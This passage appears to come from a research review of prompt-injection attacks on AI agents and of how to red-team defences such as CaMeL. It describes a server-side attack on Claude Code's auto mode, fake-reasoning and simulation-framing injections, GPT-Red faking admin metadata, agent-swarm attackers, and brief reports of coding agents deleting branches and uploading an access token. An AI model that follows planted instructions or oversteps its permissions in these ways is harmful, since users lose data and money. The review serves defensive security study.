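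1. The site made the agent's usual tool for reading pages fail, so the agent switched to a more general one.
2. The server redirected that tool to the archive, which the agent downloaded and unpacked.
3. The archive contained encoded records and a program for decoding them. The agent refused to run the program, as its safety training required.
4. The agent wrote a decoder of its own. When the decoder ran, it loaded one of Rehberger's files in place of a standard component with the same name.

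Rehberger had counted on the refusal, because a decoder that the agent wrote itself would seem safe to run. Auto mode's reviewer could examine that decoder, but the harmful code was in a downloaded file, and the reviewer does not see what tools return. This probably helped the attack succeed. Willison (2026) adds in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in a few runs the agent noticed the malicious process and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the clean-up command.

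Willison first treated the attack as prompt injection. A reader objected that the model never followed a malicious instruction, and Willison agreed and renamed it a "confused environment attack". A defender who identifies attacks by their wording would have nothing to detect. But outside data still determined which tools the agent used, so control-flow integrity failed under Peters-Gill and colleagues' definition.

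CaMeL's guarantee would have covered Rehberger's request, because a plan for summarising a page does not need to include running new code, even in a branch for a page that does not load. The weak point is again CaMeL's retry after a failed plan. The guarantee would also have been little help if the user had asked the agent to download and decode the archive, because running code would then have been in the plan and the substituted file would have done its damage during an approved step.

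This protection makes the agent less useful to programmers, because much of its usefulness comes from its readiness to work around a failed tool. TechRadar's *Agentic coding tools have access to everything they need for this* reports that researchers at Mozilla's 0din programme exploited the same readiness by giving Claude Code a project with nothing harmful in any visible file. A fake error message set off the attack, the dangerous instruction arrived only when the project ran, and the agent carried it out as if it were a routine repair.

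Rehberger reported success rates between 60% and 80% for three variants of his attack, with five runs of each. Four successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. *Defending Your Agents Against Adversarial Trajectory Guidance (And Other Gnarly Things)* (fatherlinux, 2026) describes an imitation of the attack built by the developer of a competing defence. The imitation's code did not run in any of eight trials, although the agent downloaded the files in six. The developer says he is no expert in such attacks, so his result is better evidence that the details of the attack matter than that Rehberger was wrong.

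In July 2026, a company hired by Anthropic ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. The attacks had been optimised against an older model, Opus 4.7, and counted as successful only if they caused irreversible harm such as data theft or fraud. Even without auto mode, they succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models, so the test could show little about what auto mode adds. A month later, Rehberger used a different kind of attack on Opus 5 and succeeded within a handful of tries.

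Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was as designed. He paraphrased its reply as saying that auto mode is backed by "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Rehberger and Willison both recommend running coding agents in a sandbox with restricted network access, which limits the damage whatever the agent does. Anthropic also said in its August announcement that auto mode does not eliminate risk. In October, it extended auto mode to most of its apps.

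### Injections on the public web

These cases show what skilled researchers can do to a product, but not how often criminals try. The best public measurement comes from Google, whose April 2026 study searched Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Google's team worked in three stages:

1. A program searched the pages for phrases common in known injections, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions.
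2. Google's Gemini model judged the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it belonged to the rest of the page. This removed many research papers and blog posts about prompt injection, which made up most of the early matches.
3. People checked the results.

Most of what remained was not dangerous. Some site owners played pranks, such as changing an assistant's tone. Others wanted assistants to recommend their business, add context to summaries or stay away from the site. Google found a few attempts to steal data and several to make the agent delete the user's files. These attempts were crude, and many seemed to be experiments by individual site owners. Google saw little sign of the more advanced techniques researchers had already published.

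Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not publish the counts, so readers cannot tell whether the increase was like one from 25 to 33, which could easily be chance, or one from 25,000 to 33,000. The scan counted attempts and did not measure how many agents followed the injected instructions.

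The search could find only injections that use familiar phrases on pages that Common Crawl collects. The archive leaves out most social media, any site that requires a login, and private mail and documents, the route that EchoLeak used. The search would probably have missed Rehberger's site too, because the attack was in how the server responded and in a downloadable file. Google's count is therefore best read as a count of the least sophisticated attacks.

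Successful attacks may be even harder to find. An agent can send out a stolen record in what looks like an ordinary web request, and a payment to a changed account number looks like any other payment until the real supplier complains. Developers' logs don't necessarily help. Anthropic's examples from its internal incident log, including deleted branches and an uploaded access token, are mistakes by overeager agents with no attacker involved. According to an article in SC Media, the best-known injection cases are still research demonstrations and no large public disaster has occurred. Researchers have reasons to publish the attacks they find, including rewards such as the $20,000 that Google offers for serious flaws in Chrome's agent, but criminals have good reason to keep quiet, and their victims may too.

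Public cases provide even less evidence of how well the formal designs would work in use. The agents in these cases did not separate planning from reading, and chose their steps after reading untrusted text. Few products enforce labels in ordinary code. Microsoft makes two of them, and both keep the feature off by default, so attackers have had little reason to look for ways around it.

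## How red-teaming should continue

Criminals have had little reason to attack agents with formal guarantees, so researchers will have to find most of the gaps by attacking these agents themselves, which is called red-teaming. New attacks come from public competitions, models that learn to attack by reinforcement learning, and groups of cooperating agents. The largest of these efforts tested models without their usual protections, so testers will have to adapt the methods for a system like CaMeL.

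### Public competitions

In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 attempts succeeded. Each of the 41 scenarios fixed the user's task, where the attacker's text appeared and the harmful action, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, the agent also had to give the user an answer that showed no sign of what it had done.

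Attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since replaced these models, but it is still useful to know how often an attack that beat one model worked on others. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while no attack that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Testers will therefore probably learn more by attacking the most robust model available than by collecting easy successes on weaker ones.

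Competitions produce less variety than you would expect from the number of contestants. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest family of near-identical attacks. These told the agent that it was inside a simulation, and they worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. Dziemian and colleagues sorted all the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful strategy was to plant fake reasoning that the model might mistake for its own.

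The format also limits which classes of attack can appear, so a competition like this is good at finding new wording for attacks on a model but much less likely to find a new class. Contestants controlled one passage of text, and the agent had one turn to respond. Contestants could not change how a web server behaved, as Rehberger did in his attack on Claude Code. They also could not discover a kind of harm that the organisers had not thought of, because the organisers had chosen the harmful actions.

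Other researchers can reuse the attacks if the organisers release them. For example, *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset from a challenge in which contestants adapted their attacks. Once public, however, the attacks become a fixed test.

### Trained attackers and self-play

Competitions take months to organise, but developers can run an attacking program on every new model. RL-Hammer (2025) and *Learning to Inject* (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a small model to attack a larger one. The attacker proposes some text, learns only whether it worked, and becomes more likely to produce similar text if it did. It needs no access to the target's internals. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that such attacks transfer reasonably well between models but tend to resemble each other. This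 is unsurprising, since an attacker that has found one reliable method can keep earning rewards without finding a second.

Trained attackers are useful for comparing defences. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) studied two ways of training a model to behave the same with and without an injection. One trains the model's output, and the other its internal activations. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks from one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time against output training and 29.6% against activation training. The order reversed when the researchers trained a separate attacker against each defence, with success rates of 57.4% against output training and 37.0% against activation training.

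The adaptive test used different tasks from that benchmark and had a single goal, to make the model print a set phrase. The change of tasks may explain part of the reversal, but a developer who had relied on the fixed test would probably have chosen the weaker defence.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe OpenAI's use of self-play, in which the attacker and the defenders train together:

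1. The attacker receives a goal, such as stealing a simulated password, and one place to put its text, usually a tool result.
2. It tries different texts on a defending model, sees how the model responds, and submits its best attack.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that goes beyond what a real attacker could control.
4. The attacker earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The defender earns one for resisting it and completing the user's task.
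5. Both models update, so each faces a stronger opponent in later rounds.

When trained against only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. In an early run against nine defenders, attacks that beat one did not always beat the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses.

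The finished attacker, GPT-Red, used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. In Gray Swan's scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target, it found more successful attacks than people had. After practising on a simulation, it also attacked a real vending machine business run by an AI agent. It faked metadata to make its message seem to come from an administrator, and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50.

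OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors in training every production model since GPT-5.2. GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 in Gray Swan's scenarios succeeded less than 4% of the time, and a replay of the human contestants' attacks produced no genuine successes. But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so the first result partly reflects practice against the same attacker. On harder attacks and scenarios that the researchers had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

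The most striking attack that GPT-Red found was the fake-reasoning attack, which Ye and colleagues found independently and contestants used in nearly 14,000 submissions to Gray Swan. This agreement suggests that the strategy is unusually effective against current models, but it is weak evidence that few other classes of attack exist, because GPT-Red worked under much the same limits as the contestants, editing one tool result or a few files. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

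### Groups of cooperating agents

By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks from Gray Swan's competition worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked in November whether this meant developers had solved prompt injection. To find out, they built 100 new scenarios and a stronger attacker.

In each scenario, the user's task and the attacker's goal need unrelated tools. In one, the user books a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the agent to record a particular blood pressure and heart rate. The goals are deliberately harmless so that the test measures whether the model obeys text in a tool result, separately from what it knows about security. A model may refuse to send out a password because it recognises theft, even if it would follow other planted instructions. Kurakin and colleagues add that harmless steps can be combined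 into a harmful attack. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine tasks, but together they amount to ransomware.

The attacker is a group of 16 agents in eight teams of two. Each team starts with a strategy from a collection the researchers built by attacking an older Gemini model. The agents test their texts on the target, see the best attempts so far, and share notes with their team. They also read summaries of the other teams' notes. An attempt earns partial credit if the target calls the right tool with the wrong details, so the agents can tell when they are getting close. Each agent has 20 tries, so the group can make at most 320 queries per scenario.

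The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt by the strongest group, whose agents all ran on Gemini 4 Argon.

| Target | Resisted 150 queries | Resisted the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

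Even the most robust model passed 66 of the 100 scenarios, which is compatible with a true pass rate between about 56% and 75%.

The result depended heavily on the attacker. When the attacking agents ran on any of three weaker Gemini models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 queries in all 100 scenarios. (Elsewhere, the paper gives 99.1% for one of these pairings.) A tester with only those attackers could have reported no successes in 15,000 queries. The stronger attacker succeeded in 13 scenarios with the same number of queries. It focused sooner on promising strategies and was better at making the unrelated action look like a necessary part of the user's task.

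The attacking agents also did better when they could learn from experience. In the main tests, the researchers kept the store of strategies fixed. In another test, the agents started with an empty store and added to it after each success, so they could reuse strategies from earlier scenarios in later ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance to 150 queries fell from 34% to 5%. Kurakin and colleagues do not report this test against Gemini 4 Argon, so the 66% may overstate how well that model would resist an attacker who keeps learning.

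These figures are for models rather than products, because the researchers switched off Gemini's safety classifiers and its other defences outside the model. They left the defences on in one smaller comparison, which used 80 AgentDojo scenarios and targeted Gemini 3.6 Flash. A group running on GLM-5.3 succeeded in six scenarios within 25 queries, while an existing open-source attack succeeded in two. The difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison also can't show how much the defences helped, because the scenarios, attacker and budget all differed from those in the main tests.

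The 100 scenarios would be a poor test of CaMeL because every attack goal needs a tool unrelated to the user's task, so control-flow integrity would normally stop the attack. The study is more useful to CaMeL's designers as a reason to assume that an attacker can control what the quarantined model returns. The control-flow guarantee is already based on that assumption.

### Testing a system with a guarantee

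Rewording an injection cannot break control-flow integrity, so testers of a system like CaMeL should focus mainly on the assumptions behind that guarantee and the harms it does not prevent.

Testers can check many assumptions without a language model. They can replace the quarantined model with a short program that returns the most damaging values possible. If the agent then makes a call outside its plan, they have found a fault in the interpreter without first finding an injection that works on a model. They can also give the labelling code forged sender names, quoted messages and damaged files, and check the labels it assigns. Zingrillo and colleagues did something similar when they tested COBRA's web proxy with an agent they had told to obey injected text. Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol that includes attacks on labels and probes for side channels, but their own experiment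 with Progent tried neither, so this kind of testing is still mostly a proposal.

The attacker should know the policy, as Narisetty and colleagues require in their protocol. The attacks on MELON are good evidence for this rule, because they worked better once the attacker had a description of the defence. Testers of planning agents should also reveal the plan, since a real attacker who can guess the user's request could give it to a similar planner and get a similar plan. Zingrillo and colleagues withheld the plan from the attackers in STEER-Bench, so their results don't show how much it would help.

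Some attacks should use only actions that the system authorises, as Narisetty and colleagues also propose. A tester could list every call and branch in an approved plan and ask which values would make each one harmful. The Acme assistant might pay the wrong account, pay the right account twice, or skip the invoice and report that it had nothing to pay. Branch steering shows that such attacks can work against agents with fixed plans, but there is little evidence about agents with CaMeL's full policies.

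These tests also need different scoring from STEER-Bench's, which misses harm that the agent's limits allow. Before each run, testers should write down the outcome the user wants, and afterwards compare it with what happened.

Switching off one protection at a time has the best evidence, from STEER-Bench's ablations. The same method can identify protections that reduce an agent's usefulness more than they improve its security. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested the Sanitizer with and without a second filter, which removes unnecessary private details from the agent's tool calls. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the attack success rate was zero either way, but adding the filter reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 74% to 58%. The filter might still be worth having against stronger attacks than the fixed ones in that test.

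Testers should report how much useful work the agent completes and how often it asks for approval. Most studies already measure useful work. Narisetty and colleagues propose also counting approval requests, although they did not report this count for Progent. The count doesn't show whether people read the requests. Testers could check this by planting dangerous requests among ordinary ones, as in Anthropic's study of coding agents.

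Testers also need to repeat tests when something changes, and a formal guarantee can reduce this work. A better attacking model does not weaken control-flow integrity, so testers need to recheck the interpreter only when its code changes. They should retest the labels and policies when a developer adds a tool. When models or attackers improve, they should retest whatever depends on a model's judgement, such as summaries. The results of Kurakin and colleagues support retesting with new attackers, but the rest of this schedule is a proposal. Each retest should run an attack several times, because Dziemian and colleagues found that many successful attacks failed when repeated on the same model.

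Finally, testers should turn every incident into a class of tests. After EchoLeak, for example, they would test whether any untrusted document could make Copilot leak data when it displays its answer, rather than retest only the original email. They could vary the type of document, the wording and the route by which data leaves, and keep some variants secret from the people who write the fix.

The first countermeasures in the repair of WPA2 stopped the known attack but missed its variants, which is a good argument for continuing to red-team after a fix. For agents, the evidence is indirect. GPT-5.6's results on attacks that OpenAI kept out of its training suggest that learning from examples can protect a model against related attacks, but only partly.

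### Estimating what a search has missed

Testers can estimate how likely they are to find something new if they continue the same search. Suppose they have 200 successful attacks, sorted into classes, and six of the attacks are the only ones of their class. The Good-Turing estimator gives the probability that the next success will belong to a class they have not seen:

Pr(new class) ≈ f₁ / n = 6 / 200 = 3%

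Here f₁ is the number of classes that have appeared exactly once, and n is the number of successes. The formula works because it measures how often one of the 200 attacks would belong to a new class for someone who had seen only the other 199. That is true only of the six unique attacks. If the next success comes from the same search, its class should be new about as often. The estimate is rough because it depends on only six attacks, and the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 7%.

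Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and ecologists use it to estimate how likely they are to find a new species. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, a form of software testing in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to see whether any cause an error. Each input belongs to one or more "species", which can be defined by the parts of the code that the input runs.

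The method is useful even if the testers have found no errors. An input that caused one would belong to a new species, so the next input can't be more likely to cause an error than to belong to a new species. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance of finding a new species is therefore also an upper limit on the chance of an error. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that testers can also project how this risk would fall with more tests, which can help them decide when to stop.

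CaMeL's interpreter is ordinary code, so this approach should suit it well. Testers could generate many plans and tool results and treat each combination of branches, tags and policy decisions as a species. They could then estimate how likely the next test is to produce a new species, even if no attack has succeeded.

The method is harder to apply to attacks on language models because its estimate, like the 3/n bound, covers only the search that produced the data. In Kurakin and colleagues' study, no one could have predicted from the weaker attackers' results how many scenarios the stronger one would break.

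Repeated attacks can make the estimate too low. If one contestant submitted another 200 copies of a known attack, the estimate would fall from 3% to 1.5%, although nobody would have learned anything. In a milder case, one person in Gray Swan's competition submitted 63 near-identical attacks. Testers should at least remove such copies before counting.

The estimate also depends on how broadly the testers define a class. Dziemian and colleagues first grouped their contestants' strategies into nearly 1,000 clusters, then merged these into 27. With 27 broad classes and thousands of successes, few classes are likely to appear only once, so the estimate would be close to zero, whereas it would probably be higher with 1,000 narrow classes. Testers should therefore fix their definition in advance. It would be better to define classes by what the attacker controls and which property the attack breaks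 than by wording, because a developer needs to know whether the next success will require a different kind of defence.

### The case against heavy red-teaming

One objection is that red-teaming is expensive. Training GPT-Red took as much computation as a major stage in building a commercial model. Kurakin and colleagues could make up to 32,000 queries against each target in their tests, and the results may be out of date when the next model appears. A developer could instead spend the money on an interpreter that stops every attack requiring an unplanned call, including attacks that no search has found.

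This is a good argument against developers endlessly searching for new attack wording when they have not yet built such a defence. It is a much weaker argument against testing an interpreter, its labels and its policies, which takes programmers' time but little computation. A company that sells an agent without a formal guarantee also has few ways other than red-teaming to learn how often the agent fails.

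Publishing attacks can help criminals. Because attacks on robust models transfer well, one published attack could work on many products. Dziemian and colleagues released their test environment but only 95 of the attacks, all of them against a Qwen model and none effective against any proprietary model in the study. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models and shared the full data with government institutes in Britain and the United States.

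But secrecy makes developers' claims harder to check. Kurakin and colleagues could not rerun most earlier adaptive attacks on new models, because the researchers who developed those attacks had not released their code or attacking models. The one open-source attacker they could use was weak. OpenAI's best evidence about GPT-5.6 and Google's about Gemini come from the companies' own attackers. If developers gave government institutes access to the attackers as well as the attacks, the institutes could run independent tests without either being published. Researchers can also publicly describe a new class of attack, including what the attacker controls and which property fails, while withholding the text that makes it work.

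Heavy red-teaming can also lead developers to train a model on the same kinds of attack they use to test it. OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to produce training attacks and to test the trained model. Wallace and colleagues reduce the problem by holding back some datasets and the strongest attacks, but an attacker the developer has never had access to would be a better test.

Developers who write policies by hand can make the same mistake. If they add an exception after every failed test, they may end up with a policy that scores perfectly but covers little beyond the test cases. To detect this, testers need to reserve whole classes of attack that the policy's developers never see, and replace any class once its details become known.
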